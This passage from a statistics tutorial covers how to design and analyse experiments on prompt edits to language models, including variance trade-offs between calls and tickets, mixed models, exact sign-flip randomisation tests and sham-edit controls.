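When new blocks require no extra resources, one call per version always gives the most precise estimate for a fixed number of calls. The response term in the variance of the mean, 4,000/(kB), depends only on the total number of calls, while the effect term, 218/B, falls with every new block. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) derives the same rule for prompts and responses. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) derives it for agents, adding that extra trials are the only option once the tasks run out. But with a single call per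 version, the researcher cannot separate the two kinds of variance. To separate them, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, recommend a pilot with two or three runs of each problem.

Miller's sample-size formula uses the same variance. For an 80% chance of detecting a true mean effect of δ points at the 0.05 level, the experiment needs about 7.85 × Var(d)/δ² blocks. Detecting a 10-point effect would take 21 tickets and 4,200 calls in total at 100 calls per version, or 33 tickets and 1,320 calls at 20 per version. Ten tickets with 100 calls per version give an 80% chance of detection only if the true mean effect is at least 14 points. The actual requirements are slightly higher because the formula uses a normal approximation, which underestimates the number of blocks needed when there are so few.

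All of this assumes that the claim covers an unlimited supply of tickets. If it covers a fixed list, testing more of the list leaves less to infer. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) gives the adjustment, which is to multiply the effect term by the untested share of the list. For a claim about 40 particular tickets, testing a random ten would give a standard error of 4.5 points. Testing all 40 would leave only response variance and reduce the standard error to 1.0.

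### When more calls on the same tickets are worthwhile

More calls per ticket help when the edit has nearly the same effect on every ticket. Suppose the true effect had a standard deviation of 3 points across tickets, so that τ² was 9 instead of 218. With ten tickets, the standard error would be 6.4 points at 10 calls per version on each ticket, 2.2 at 100 and 1.1 at 1,000. Adding tickets would have little advantage over adding calls, since spreading a total of 1,000 calls per version over 1,000 tickets instead of ten would reduce the standard error only from 2.2 to 2.0.

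Response variance and effect variance contribute equally to the standard error when the number of calls per version equals the ratio of response variance per call to effect variance. In the running example, that ratio is 4,000/218, or about 18 calls. Beyond that, effect variance is the larger contributor. If the effect variance τ² were 9, the contributions would be equal at about 444 calls.

More calls can also make sense when new blocks are expensive. Someone has to find or write each ticket, prepare the edits and check that they change nothing else. Let c_b be the cost of preparing a block, c_c the cost of a call, n the number of versions and v the response variance per call. The total cost is B(c_b + nkc_c), and the variance of the mean effect is (τ² + v/k)/B. For a fixed budget, the variance is smallest when

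k = √(v × c_b / (n × τ² × c_c))

Zhou and colleagues give the formula for n = 1, which applies when measuring a model's score on one version of each problem. The best number of calls grows with the square root of the cost ratio, so doubling the calls is worthwhile only if preparing a block becomes four times as expensive.

If a new ticket with its four edits costs as much as 100 calls, the formula gives 19 calls per version. The original design of ten tickets with 100 calls per version costs as much as 10 × (100 + 500) = 6,000 calls. The same budget would cover 30 tickets with 20 calls per version, which would lower the standard error from 5.1 to 3.7 points. A hundred calls per version would be the best choice only if a ticket cost as much as about 2,700 calls.

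The exact number of calls per version matters little. At the same total cost, 40 tickets with 10 calls per version give a standard error of 3.9 points, and 20 tickets with 40 calls per version give 4.0. Blocks can also receive different numbers of calls. In *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026) divided a budget of 1,100 outputs between testing different coding tasks and repeating selected ones, which reduced the median width of the confidence intervals by 30.6% compared with uniform random sampling. Having very few blocks limits how small the p-value of a randomisation test can be, however many calls each block receives.

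In some experiments the researcher can remove response variance altogether. Miller points out that if the model gives its decision in the first token and the provider reveals the token probabilities, a single call gives the exact rate. This does not work when the model reasons before it decides, because the probability then depends on the reasoning it wrote in that call. For the ten tickets, removing response variance would reduce the standard error only to 4.7 points.

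### Which kind of variance is larger in practice

Wang measured both kinds of variation in paired comparisons between language models on many benchmarks, calling variation between calls "prediction noise" and variation between questions "data noise". At temperatures from 0.7 to 1, with one response per question, prediction noise was usually larger. On MATH500, the standard error from data noise was typically less than half of that from prediction noise. The gap was wider when Wang compared two training runs that started from the same model on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks. There the data standard error was about one sixth of the prediction standard error, so making them equal would take about 36 responses per task.

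On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, prediction noise dominated at a temperature of 0.8 and data noise dominated at 0.2, while total noise stayed about the same. Wang's data all come from tests with right and wrong answers, and his analysis does not adjust for related questions.

Wang's results describe the variance of a single response, so they don't contradict the advice to add tickets. In the running example, response variance is also much larger than effect variance at one call per version, by a factor of 18, but it is the smaller of the two after averaging 100 calls per version. Wang's finding is a good reason to make more than one call when the set of questions is fixed, but not to make hundreds when new blocks are easy to obtain.

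Zhou and colleagues found less benefit from repetition. They had 16 models solve 99 programming problems five times with each of two prompts, at a temperature of 0.3 where the provider allowed it. On average, a model got the same result on all five runs for about 80% of problems. Unlimited repetition would have narrowed the confidence interval for the median model's score by only 14%, and by 23% at most. Their result differs from Wang's partly because of the low temperature and partly because they measured single models' scores. Differences in difficulty between problems add their full variance to a single model's score, but largely cancel in a paired comparison. Similarly, in the running example, response variance per call is 5 times the variance between tickets for the unedited rate, but 18 times the effect variance for the block difference.

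Engineers at the job site Indeed made the measurement that comes closest to testing a prompt edit. They gave five open models multiple-choice questions in mathematics and biology, five times with an instruction to think step by step and five times with an instruction to answer directly, and estimated the intraclass correlation of the difference in accuracy.

| Model | Effect on mathematics score (points) | Intraclass correlation of the difference | Interval width with 5 runs, relative to 1 run |
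|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemma 3 12B | +42.3 | 0.89 | 0.97 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | +26.7 | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| Llama 3 8B | +7.6 | 0.29 | 0.64 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | −0.2 | 0.07 | 0.49 |
| Qwen 3 8B | −1.0 | 0.02 | 0.46 |

For Gemma 3 12B, running each question five times narrowed the interval by only 3%, because the instruction reliably helped on some questions and not on others. For Qwen 3 8B, it narrowed the interval by more than half. In the running example, the corresponding correlation is 218/4,218, or 0.05. With the same edit, repeated runs can narrow the interval a little or a lot depending on the model, so a researcher needs to run a pilot on the model under test. The engineers did not fix which host answered each request, so some of the variation between runs may come from differences between hosts.

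### Variance that neither calls nor tickets reduce

Some sources of variance affect all blocks at once. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, estimated how much items, prompt wordings, models and repeated calls each contribute to the variance of an average score. On AILuminate, a safety benchmark, the choice of judge (the language model that labels each response as safe or unsafe) accounted for 43.8% of the variance, disagreement between judges about particular items for another 16.7%, and prompt wording for less than 0.5%. Using three prompts and three judges instead of one of each would have cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. Using five prompts, three judges and eight repetitions would have cut it by only a further 5%, at 120 times the original cost.

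On MMLU, a multiple-choice test that needs no judge, differences between questions in the same category accounted for 72.2% of the variance and all the prompt terms together for 2.7%. But Messing had excluded a fifth wording. It did not ask for a letter as the answer, and many responses were cut off as a result. Counting those responses as wrong would have raised the prompt terms' share to 70%.

In the ticket experiment, software can read the yes/no decision directly. If the model wrote free text and a judge decided whether it amounted to an escalation, the judge would become part of the measurement. If the judge were equally strict with both versions, much of its error would cancel in the block difference. But if the statement of authority directly affected the judge's decisions, all the block differences would shift in the same direction, and adding tickets would not average out the shift.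 Anand derives the equivalent result for benchmarks, where the error from a judge favouring one system over another depends on the number of judges, not the number of items.

### Three ways to analyse the same data

The simplest analysis reduces the 2,000 calls to ten block differences and treats those as the data. Their mean is 14.5 points with a standard error of 5.08, so it is 2.85 standard errors from zero. Because the standard error is estimated from only ten values, the researcher compares this ratio with a t distribution with 9 degrees of freedom, which has heavier tails than the normal distribution. The p-value is 0.019, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 3 to 26 points.

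To use cluster-robust standard errors, the researcher keeps all 2,000 calls as separate rows and estimates the effect of the edit with a regression. The researcher adds up the residuals (the deviations from the fitted values) within each ticket before squaring them, so that correlated deviations count together. With equal numbers of calls per ticket, Miller's formula for paired, clustered data simplifies to √2,322.5/10, or 4.82 points. This calculation uses the same deviations as the one based on block averages, but divides by 10 where that one divides by 9. If the researcher also uses the normal distribution, the p-value is 0.003 instead of 0.019.

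Miller's examples have between 250 and 1,045 clusters, where the discrepancy is negligible. With ten clusters and normally distributed block differences, this version of the test would give a false alarm about 10% of the time instead of 5%. Multiplying the variance by 10/9 and using the t distribution with 9 degrees of freedom gives the same result as the block averages. The cluster bootstrap, which resamples whole tickets and recalculates the mean each time, also gives a standard error of about 4.8 here. Indeed's engineers recommend it, and it worked well in their simulations with 100 to 400 inputs. However, they cite work by Field and Welsh in which the method consistently underestimated the variance with far fewer clusters.

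A mixed-effects model describes the sources of variance explicitly. For call j on version x of ticket i, where x is 0 without the edit and 1 with it, a linear version is

y_ijx = α + u_i + (β + s_i)x + e_ijx

Here α is the average unedited rate and β is the average effect. The random intercept u_i allows each ticket its own baseline, the random slope s_i, with variance τ², allows it its own effect, and e_ijx is the variation from call to call. With equal numbers of calls and the usual estimation method (restricted maximum likelihood), this model gives the same standard error, 5.08 points, as the block averages.

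Many researchers include only the random intercept. This removes the baseline differences, which pairing has already removed, but it assumes that the edit has the same effect on every ticket. The model then treats differences in the effect as independent noise across the 2,000 calls. In the running example, the standard error is 2.03 points, even lower than the 2.23 points from pooling all calls. The table compares the results.

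| Analysis | Standard error (points) | Effect / standard error | p-value |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All calls pooled | 2.23 | 6.5 | 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Mixed model, random intercept only | 2.03 | 7.1 | 10⁻¹² |
| Cluster-robust, no correction for few blocks | 4.82 | 3.0 | 0.003 |
| Cluster-robust, corrected, 9 degrees of freedom | 5.08 | 2.85 | 0.019 |
| Mixed model with random slope, 9 degrees of freedom | 5.08 | 2.85 | 0.019 |
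| Block averages, 9 degrees of freedom | 5.08 | 2.85 | 0.019 |

A random intercept is sufficient when there is only one call per version. Mandujano Reyes compared six models on 1,497 questions, with one response per model and question. A statistical model with random intercepts for subject and question gave a standard error of 0.0130 for a difference between two models, close to the 0.0128 from a paired test. With one response per cell, differences in effect and call-to-call variation are both part of the residual, so the standard error includes both. With repeated calls, the same formula gives a standard error that is too small.

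The random slope is easy to leave out. The sample code in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* includes only random intercepts, though a note says slopes may be necessary if the condition varies within sessions or items. *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025), a study of moral dilemmas, compares three mixed models. All three allow baselines to differ between dilemmas, and one also allows the effect of repetition to differ, but none allows the effect of interest, that of the group condition, to differ. If that effect does vary between dilemmas, the study's standard errors are likely to be too small, although its conclusion may still be right.

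Even a correctly specified mixed model can fail with few blocks. Mandujano Reyes found that software fitting a random intercept to weakly clustered yes/no data could estimate the variance components as zero, which turned the model into an ordinary regression without clustering. If the same happens to the slope variance, the model reduces to the intercept-only analysis. Many researchers prefer a logistic mixed model for yes/no decisions, but it estimates an average change in log-odds, which is different from an average change in percentage points.

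When every block has the same number of calls, block averages give the same answer as the correct versions of the other analyses and are easier to get right. Mixed models are more useful when the data have further levels, such as tickets within templates, or when many calls fail and leave the blocks unequal. With unequal blocks, the analyses also estimate slightly different quantities, because unweighted block averages count every ticket equally while a pooled regression gives more weight to tickets with more calls. In every analysis, the p-value of 0.019 depends on the block differences being roughly normally distributed, which ten tickets are too few to check.

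## The paired randomisation test on blocks

The paired randomisation test uses the same ten block differences as the t-test but does not assume they are normally distributed. It compares their sum with the sums that would have resulted if the edited and unedited versions of some tickets had swapped labels. Swapping the labels on ticket 1 changes its difference from +40 to −40 points, so statisticians also call the method a sign-flip test. If the statement of authority makes no difference, the labels are arbitrary, and a sum as large as the observed one should not be rare among the alternatives.

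### Counting the sign patterns

For an experiment with B blocks, the procedure is as follows:

1. In each block, average the calls on each version and take the block difference.
2. Add up the B block differences.
3. Keep the sizes of the differences, give each one a plus or a minus sign in every possible combination, and add up each combination. There are 2^B of these sign patterns, including the observed one.
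4. Count the patterns whose sum is at least as large as the observed sum, and divide by 2^B. This gives the one-sided p-value. For the two-sided p-value, count the sums that are at least as far from zero in either direction.

All the calls on a ticket change labels together, so making more calls does not create more patterns. Using the mean instead of the sum gives the same p-value, because it divides every sum by the same number.

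In the authority comparison, the ten differences add up to 145 points. With all plus signs, they would add up to 175. Giving a minus sign to differences that total x points lowers the sum to 175 − 2x, so the sum is at least 145 only if x is 15 or less. The table lists every sign pattern that meets this condition.

| Total size of differences with a minus sign | Tickets with a minus sign | Patterns | Sum |
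|---:|---|---:|---:|
| 0 | none | 1 | 175 |
| 5 | 8 or 9 | 2 | 165 |
| 10 | 6, 7 or 10 alone, or 8 and 9 together | 4 | 155 |
| 15 | 5 alone, or one of 6, 7 and 10 with one of 8 and 9 | 7 | 145 |

In total, 14 of the 1,024 patterns have a sum of 145 or more, so the one-sided p-value is 0.014. Reversing all the signs in these patterns gives another 14 with a sum of −145 or less, so the two-sided p-value is 28/1,024, or 0.027. The two-sided value is appropriate here because the researcher did not rule out in advance that a statement of authority might lower the escalation rate.

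Seven of the 14 patterns give exactly the observed sum, and leaving them out would wrongly halve the p-value. Software can leave them out by accident when it adds decimal fractions, because rounding can make equal sums differ slightly. If every version has the same number of calls, adding whole-number counts of escalations avoids this.

### Why the patterns are equally likely

The p-value is correct only if all 1,024 sign patterns are equally likely when the edit has no effect. A physical coin toss can guarantee this. The statistician Ronald Fisher explained the principle in 1935 with an experiment on a lady and eight cups of tea. Four cups had the milk poured first and four had the tea poured first. He presented them in random order, and she had to identify the four with milk first.

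There are 70 ways to choose four cups out of eight. Because Fisher set the order at random, a lady who cannot taste the difference has a 1 in 70 chance of choosing the right four, even if she tends to guess in a particular pattern. Hemerik and Goeman (2019), in *Another look at the Lady Tasting Tea*, point out that this argument relies only on the experimenter's randomisation, not on assumptions about how the lady answers.

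The same reasoning applies to blocks of two slots, such as two very similar tickets, if a coin flip determines which slot receives the edit. When the edit has no effect, each slot produces the same result with or without it, so the flip determines only which result is labelled "edited". With ten fair coin flips, one per block, all 1,024 patterns are therefore equally likely.

Most experiments on prompts do not use a coin in this way. In the running example, every ticket receives both versions, and the researcher always subtracts the unedited rate from the edited one. Researchers usually justify the test by assuming that the block differences are independent and, under the null hypothesis, symmetric about zero, so that each is as likely to be +d as −d for any size d. Given the ten sizes, every combination of signs is then equally likely. Hemerik and Goeman reserve the term "randomisation test"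 for tests based on physical randomisation, which excludes a sign-flip test that relies only on symmetry. Many researchers use the term for both.

Under either justification, the comparison needs the right set of patterns. Hemerik and Goeman warn against shuffling data between two groups using only "balanced" shuffles, which move exactly half of each group to the other. Such a test can reject far too often. Reversing exactly five of the ten tickets each time would be a similar mistake. None of the 252 ways to do this gives a sum of 145 points, so the one-sided p-value would appear to be at most 1/253, or 0.004, instead of 0.014.

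Random call order gives the usual design some of the coin's advantage. Suppose the researcher sends the 200 requests on a ticket in random order, with 100 for each version. Any order is as likely as the same order with the versions swapped. If the edit has no effect, swapping the versions leaves the responses unchanged and reverses the sign of the ticket's difference. This remains true even if the provider updates the model halfway through, so such an update doesn't invalidate the test.

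The model may still respond similarly to tickets that share a template or edit wording, so putting the tickets in random order does not make them independent.

### Did the edit change anything, or does it have an average effect?

An edit can have "no effect" in two senses. The sharp null hypothesis is that the edit changes nothing in any block tested. The average null hypothesis is that its effect averages zero over the population of blocks, so the edit could still raise the rate on some tickets and lower it on others.

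The researcher can test the sharp null hypothesis directly by shuffling the labels of individual calls within each ticket. If the edit changes nothing, any set of 100 of the 200 calls on a ticket was equally likely to be labelled "edited". In the authority comparison, this shuffling produces mean differences with a standard deviation of about 2.1 points. The observed difference of 14.5 points is about 7 standard deviations from zero, so the statement of authority almost certainly changed the model's decisions on at least one of these ten tickets.

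However, a few tickets could produce such a result on their own. Suppose the edit raised the escalation rate from 40% to 80% on two tickets and left it at 40% on the other eight. The mean difference would be 8 points. In the test that shuffles calls, this is about 3.6 standard deviations from zero, with a p-value of about 0.0003. The sign-flip test on blocks would give a p-value of 0.5, because half of all sign patterns give the two large differences the same sign, and so a mean as far from zero as the observed one. The researcher would have strong evidence that the edit affects two tickets and almost none that it raises the rate on tickets in general.

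#### A test for a single prompt

With only one prompt, shuffling calls is the only one of these tests that can be used. In *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (2025), Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar developed a version of this test for free-text responses, called distribution-based perturbation analysis. It tests whether a model's responses to a prompt follow the same distribution before and after a change.

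The researcher collects k responses to the original prompt and k to the changed prompt, then measures how similar pairs of responses are in meaning using embeddings, which represent a text's meaning as a list of numbers. This gives one set of similarities among the original responses and another between the original responses and the responses to the changed prompt. The test statistic is the divergence between these two sets. To find out how large the divergence would be by chance, the researcher pools all 2k responses and repeatedly splits them at random into two groups of k, recalculating the divergence each time. Shuffling the similarities instead would be wrong because they are correlated, since each response contributes to many of them.

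In one case study, Rauba and colleagues gave models a healthcare question, with and without an instruction to take on a role. Four roles were medical, such as doctor or nurse, and four were not, such as comedian or child. None of the medical roles significantly changed the responses of GPT-4 or GPT-3.5, while the non-medical roles did in five of eight cases. The pattern was much less clear among seven smaller models. Gemma-2-9B's responses changed significantly with three of the medical roles and none of the non-medical ones.

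Rauba and colleagues conclude that the smaller models are less robust. The test shows which instructions changed the responses to one healthcare question, but not how the models respond to healthcare questions in general. A statistically significant change may also be small, since the test detects smaller differences as k grows. A non-significant result means the test found no change in the chosen measure of similarity, but the responses could still differ in other ways.

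For yes/no decisions, the researcher can use the difference in decision rates as the test statistic, without embeddings. On ticket 1, shuffling the 200 calls gives a p-value below one in ten million. On ticket 9, where the rate fell from 20% to 15%, the p-value is about 0.46.

#### What the sign-flip test assumes about other tickets

The sign-flip test is also valid for the sharp null hypothesis. If the edit changes nothing and both versions have the same number of calls, their observed rates differ only by chance, so each difference is distributed symmetrically about zero. The test's advantage is that it also works for the average null hypothesis, provided the effects in the population are symmetric about zero when their average is zero.

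In the earlier example, the effect was +15 points on half of the company's tickets and −15 on the other half. A test on the pooled calls would wrongly detect an average effect in about 40% of samples of ten tickets. With enough calls to measure each ticket's effect precisely, the sign-flip test would do so in about 2% of samples, because it would reject the null hypothesis only when at least nine of the ten effects had the same sign.

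The test can fail badly when the effects are asymmetric. Suppose the statement of authority raises the rate by 5 points on 90% of tickets and lowers it by 45 points on the remaining 10%. The average effect is zero, but a random sample of ten tickets has a 35% chance of including none of the rare ones. In those samples, with precise measurements, all ten differences would be +5 and the two-sided p-value would be 0.002. The test would therefore reject a true average null hypothesis in 35% of samples instead of 5%. The paired t-test would fail in the same samples.

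This is why a randomisation test of an average ("weak") null hypothesis is generally not exact, as *Randomized Empirical Processes by Algebraic Groups, and Tests for Weak Null Hypotheses* (2019) notes. The error shrinks as the number of blocks grows, because a larger sample is more likely to include the rare tickets in roughly the right proportion. With 100 tickets from the same population, the false rejection rate would be about 7%.

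Making more calls on the same tickets brings the sampling error in each block difference closer to normal, and therefore closer to symmetric. Economists use the same argument to justify sign flips when they have a few large clusters of data, such as regions or schools. *Combining Clusters for the Approximate Randomization Test* (2025) explains that the test is valid with a fixed number of clusters if the estimate from each cluster becomes normal as the cluster grows. But in that setting, all the clusters estimate the same parameter. If the true effect varies between tickets, more calls measure that variation more precisely but don't make it symmetric.

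The ten differences in the authority comparison are fairly symmetric around their mean of 14.5 points, with the largest deviations at +25.5 and −24.5. Such a small sample could still miss a rare type of ticket on which the edit has a large opposite effect. If the researcher has reason to expect such tickets, the best remedy is to include more tickets in the sample.

### The smallest possible p-value

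With B blocks, at least two of the 2^B sign patterns are as extreme as the observed one: the observed pattern and the pattern with every sign reversed. The two-sided p-value therefore cannot be smaller than 2/2^B, or 2^(1−B).

| Blocks | Sign patterns | Smallest two-sided p-value |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 3 | 8 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 32 | 0.063 |
| 6 | 64 | 0.031 |
| 8 | 256 | 0.0078 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 0.0020 |
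| 16 | 65,536 | 0.00003 |

An experiment with three tickets cannot give a two-sided p-value below 0.25, even if the edit raises the escalation rate from 0% to 100% on all of them and the researcher makes a million calls. The test needs at least six blocks to reach 0.05. *On the Implementation of Approximate Randomization Tests in Linear Models* (Cai, Kim and colleagues, 2021) describes the method as suitable for as few as five clusters, but with five clusters a two-sided test can reject only at a looser level such as 0.10.

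Testing several hypotheses requires more blocks, because a correction lowers the threshold for the smallest p-value. *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* (Meng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared methods for training language agents, using exact sign-flip tests on eight pairs of training runs. With six comparisons, Holm correction required the smallest p-value to be at most 0.0083. A two-sided test on eight pairs could reach this only if all eight differences had the same sign.

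Blocks with a difference of exactly zero do not count towards B in the formula, because reversing the sign of zero changes nothing. This matters when the model's decisions rarely vary. If an edit changes the decision on only four of 50 tickets, with one call per version, the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2^(1−4), or 0.125.

### When there are too many patterns to list

A computer can quickly go through the roughly one million patterns for 20 blocks, but 50 blocks have about 10^15. The usual solution is to draw a random sample of m patterns by giving each difference a random sign. If b of their sums are at least as extreme as the observed one, b/m seems the natural p-value, but it is slightly too small. In *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, Phipson and Smyth (2010) show that the correct formula is

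p = (b + 1)/(m + 1)

To see why, suppose the null hypothesis is true and no two sums are equal. The observed sum is then equally likely to have any rank among the m + 1 sums, so b is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to m. The probability that b or fewer sums beat the observed one is therefore (b + 1)/(m + 1). With 20 random patterns and a threshold of 0.05, a researcher using b/m would reject the null hypothesis when b is 0 or 1, which happens 2 times in 21, or 9.5% of the time.

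*Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) derives the formula another way, by counting the observed pattern as one of the patterns drawn. The formula is slightly conservative if the random patterns can include duplicates or the observed pattern itself. This conservatism is noticeable only when there are few possible patterns, and the researcher can then list them all instead.

The difference between b/m and (b + 1)/(m + 1) is small for a single test but can be serious across many tests. Phipson and Smyth give the example of testing 30,000 genes with 1,000 random permutations each. Even if no gene had any effect, about 30 would have a p-value of exactly zero under the b/m rule. Corrections for multiple testing multiply each p-value by some number, so a p-value of zero would stay zero and remain significant however strict the correction.

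For 50 tickets, 10,000 random patterns are usually enough. If the true p-value is 0.05, the estimate has a standard error of about 0.002. Drawing more patterns makes this estimate more precise but doesn't add evidence about the edit.

### A confidence interval from the same test

The researcher can also use sign flips to estimate the size of the effect. To test whether the average effect could be 5 points, for example, they subtract 5 from each block difference and run the test on the results. Repeating this for every possible effect and keeping the values with a p-value above 0.05 gives a 95% confidence interval. For the authority comparison, the interval runs from 2.5 to about 26 points, close to the t-test's 3 to 26 points. The sign-flip interval assumes that the differences are symmetric around the true average effect. Cai and colleagues prove that, for a single effect, an interval built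 this way has no gaps.

They also show that dividing the observed effect by its standard error does not change the result of the sign-flip test. Reversing the signs of differences leaves the sum of their squares unchanged, so a sign pattern with a larger sum of differences always has a larger t statistic. The sign-flip test and the t-test therefore rank the patterns identically and differ only in how they compute the p-value.

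### Comparison with related tests

For the authority data, the **paired t-test** gives a two-sided p-value of 0.019, compared with 0.027 for the sign-flip test. The difference is small here but can grow when one block has an unusually large effect. If the statement of authority had raised the rate on ticket 1 from 40% to 100% instead of 80%, the t-test's p-value would have risen to 0.030, because the larger difference increases the standard error. The sign-flip p-value would have stayed the same, since none of the 14 patterns gives ticket 1 a minus sign.

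Removing ticket 1 would raise the sign-flip p-value to 28/512, or 0.055. The result depends on every ticket more than one might expect from a p-value of 0.027, so a researcher should report all ten differences.

The **sign test** uses only the direction of each difference. Eight of the ten tickets have a positive difference. If positive and negative differences were equally likely, the chance of a split at least this uneven would be 112/1,024, or 0.11. Ignoring the sizes makes the test less sensitive here, because the two negative differences are among the smallest. The sign test does not require symmetry, but it tests a different null hypothesis, that the median effect is zero. In the population where 90% of tickets rise by 5 points and 10% fall by 45, the median effect is +5, so rejecting that hypothesis would be correct.

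In *AICO*, Giesecke, Horel and Jirachotkulthorn (2025) use a sign test to assess whether a feature matters to a prediction model. For each case, they calculate how much the model's score changes when the model receives the feature's actual value instead of a baseline value, then test whether the median change is above zero. When the data include repeated observations of one unit, such as a customer over several months, they average the changes within that unit before testing. The researcher likewise averages calls within a ticket.

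**McNemar's test** is for experiments with one yes/no decision per version of each block, such as the loan experiment by Arcuschin and colleagues. It uses only the blocks where the two versions get different decisions. Every block difference is −1, 0 or +1, and the exact McNemar test gives the same p-value as the sign-flip test. If the model is called several times on each version, pairing up the calls and treating each pair as a separate case would be pseudoreplication.

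### A trial with 16 coin-assigned blocks

*Does the way we write a theory change the program* (Panossian, 2026) reports SPECFORM, a trial that used a physical randomisation and an exact sign-flip test. The trial tested whether the format of an instruction affects how consistently two language models turn a psychological theory into a computer program. One format was connected prose. The other, called an intervention contract, put the same statements on separate lines labelled "hold fixed", "intervene" and "required direction".

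The trial had 16 blocks, each with two slots. A random bit for each block determined which slot received the contract and which received the prose. The bits came from a public random-number source run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Panossian sealed the analysis plan before the source published them, so he could not have chosen the analysis to suit the assignment.

In each slot, GPT-5.4 and GPT-4.1 each translated five theories into programs of 11 equations, which required 10 calls. The trial therefore used 16 × 2 × 10 = 320 calls, but Panossian counted 16 independent units.

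Software then measured how differently the two models' programs for the same theory responded to changes in their inputs. If d_prose and d_contract are the average distances between the programs in a block, the main measure is

M = 2(d_prose − d_contract)/(d_prose + d_contract)

A positive M means the contract format made the programs more similar. Swapping the labels on a block reverses the sign of its M, so under the sharp null hypothesis that format makes no difference in any slot, all 2^16 = 65,536 sign patterns are equally likely.

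Panossian scored the same 320 programs in two stages, first changing one input at a time and then two together. In each stage, he analysed the responses on their original scale (linear) and after replacing their sizes with ranks. The table shows the average M and the number of patterns with a sum at least as large as the observed sum.

| Stage | Scale | Mean M | Patterns | One-sided p-value |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
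| One input | Linear | 0.031 | 26,150 | 0.399 |
| One input | Rank | −0.038 | 55,502 | 0.847 |
| Two inputs | Linear | 0.517 | 82 | 0.0013 |
| Two inputs | Rank | 0.069 | 1,866 | 0.028 |

The plan required a mean M of at least 0.15 and a p-value of at most 0.05 on both scales in both stages, along with many other criteria. Of the 108 checks, 19 passed, and the verdict was "not supported" for both stages and the whole trial. Another main measure tested whether each program was closer to the other model's program for the same theory than to one for a different theory. With the contract format, it was closer in 47% to 52% of comparisons, which is about chance level and far below the required 80%.

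The two-input result on the linear scale is the strongest evidence of an effect. It was the only one of 20 tests with a p-value below the Bonferroni-corrected threshold of 0.0025 (0.05 divided by 20). Removing the block with the largest value raised the p-value only to 0.0025 on the linear scale, but from 0.028 to 0.057 on the rank scale. Panossian could not determine whether the linear scale exaggerates the effect or the rank scale compresses it. The failed verdict does not show that the formats are equivalent, because the trial did not include a comparison with a known effect to check that the method could detect one.

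The random bits make the test exact for the sharp null hypothesis. The 16 blocks are not a sample of all possible theories and instructions, so Panossian limits his conclusions to the blocks, models and formats in the trial.

Panossian wrongly states that if only 11 of the 16 blocks point in the same direction, the one-sided p-value cannot reach 0.05, whatever the sizes of their effects. His own two-input result on the rank scale has 11 positive blocks and a p-value of 0.028. His claim is true of the sign test, which gives 0.038 for 12 positive blocks and 0.105 for 11, but the trial used the sum of the differences. With that statistic, even five positive blocks can be enough. If those five had equally large effects and the other 11 had tiny negative ones, only sign patterns with all five large differences positive would reach the observed sum. That is 1 in 32 patterns, so the one-sided p-value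 would be 0.031.

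## Edits that carry a feature, and the controls they need

A p-value can be correct and still support a false claim about what drove a model's decision. The paired randomisation test gives 0.027 for the authority comparison, but that p-value applies to the whole edit. If the added sentence is "I am the head of operations here", it states the sender's rank, but it also makes the ticket longer, moves other text down, introduces the word "operations" and makes the tone more formal. Any of these changes could raise the escalation rate. More calls or more tickets would not separate their effects from the effect of rank, because every edited ticket contains all of them.

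Epidemiologists call a treatment compound when it can happen in several ways that may have different effects. For example, how losing ten kilos affects a person's health depends on whether exercise or illness caused the loss. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) apply this idea to prompts in *Compared to What?*. A researcher can change a feature of a prompt only by changing its text, and two sentences that express the same feature may affect the model differently. They therefore argue that the researcher should compare the edit with a harmless change to the text as well as with the unedited prompt.

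### Three comparisons

The table lists three comparisons, from weakest to strongest.

| Comparison | What it can rule out | What could still explain a difference |
|---|---|---|
| More calls on the unedited prompt | Variation between calls | Any property of the edit |
| Sham edit of similar size in the same place | A general sensitivity to changed text | Other content or the tone of the added sentence |
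| Matched alternative that differs only in the feature | Length, position, sentence structure and most of the wording | Anything else the changed words convey |

Repeated calls on the unedited ticket can show that the edit changed something, but give no clue as to what.

A sham edit for the authority family could be "I am writing from the north office." It has as many words as the authority sentence and goes in the same place, but mentions no rank. If it raises the escalation rate just as much, the claim about authority has no support. Rastogi's irrelevant sentence was this kind of control.

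A matched alternative would be "I am the trainee in operations here." Only the rank differs, so the department and the tone can no longer explain a difference in the escalation rate. But this compares high rank with low rank, so the researcher also needs the escalation rate without either edit to tell whether the senior title raises it or the junior one lowers it. ICE-Guard's authority edits were also matched alternatives, since both versions of a vignette named a source for the same share recommendation.

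*What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (Shah, Kakade and Patel, 2026) used matched alternatives to test whether language models notice that an answer cites an outdated technical standard. In one version of each item, a newer standard had already replaced the cited one. The other version changed only the date in the question, to a time before the replacement, so the same citation was correct. In a pilot, one open model flagged almost every old citation whatever the date. Without the second version, it would have seemed good at finding outdated standards.

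A second control in the same study shows the limits of matching. The researchers paired each replaced standard with one that a newer document had updated but not replaced, matching on features such as publication dates and title similarity. They found only after the experiment that a replacement usually repeats much of the old standard's abstract, while an update does not. When the titles were nearly identical, the median similarity between the old and new abstracts was 0.80 for replacements and 0.17 for updates. The models could have used this overlap to tell replacements from updates.

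### Testing the edit against the sham

Let u, s and e be a ticket's escalation rates without an edit, with the sham edit and with the authority edit. The contrast between the two edits is

(e − u) − (s − u) = e − s

The unedited rate cancels, so the test needs only the two edited versions. The unedited version is still useful for checking whether the sham itself has an effect.

The original ticket experiment had no sham edit. Suppose the researcher adds one, calls the model 100 times on the sham-edited version of each ticket, and gets these rates.

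| Ticket | Unedited (%) | Sham (%) | Authority (%) | Authority minus sham (points) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 40 | 55 | 80 | +25 |
| 2 | 30 | 40 | 65 | +25 |
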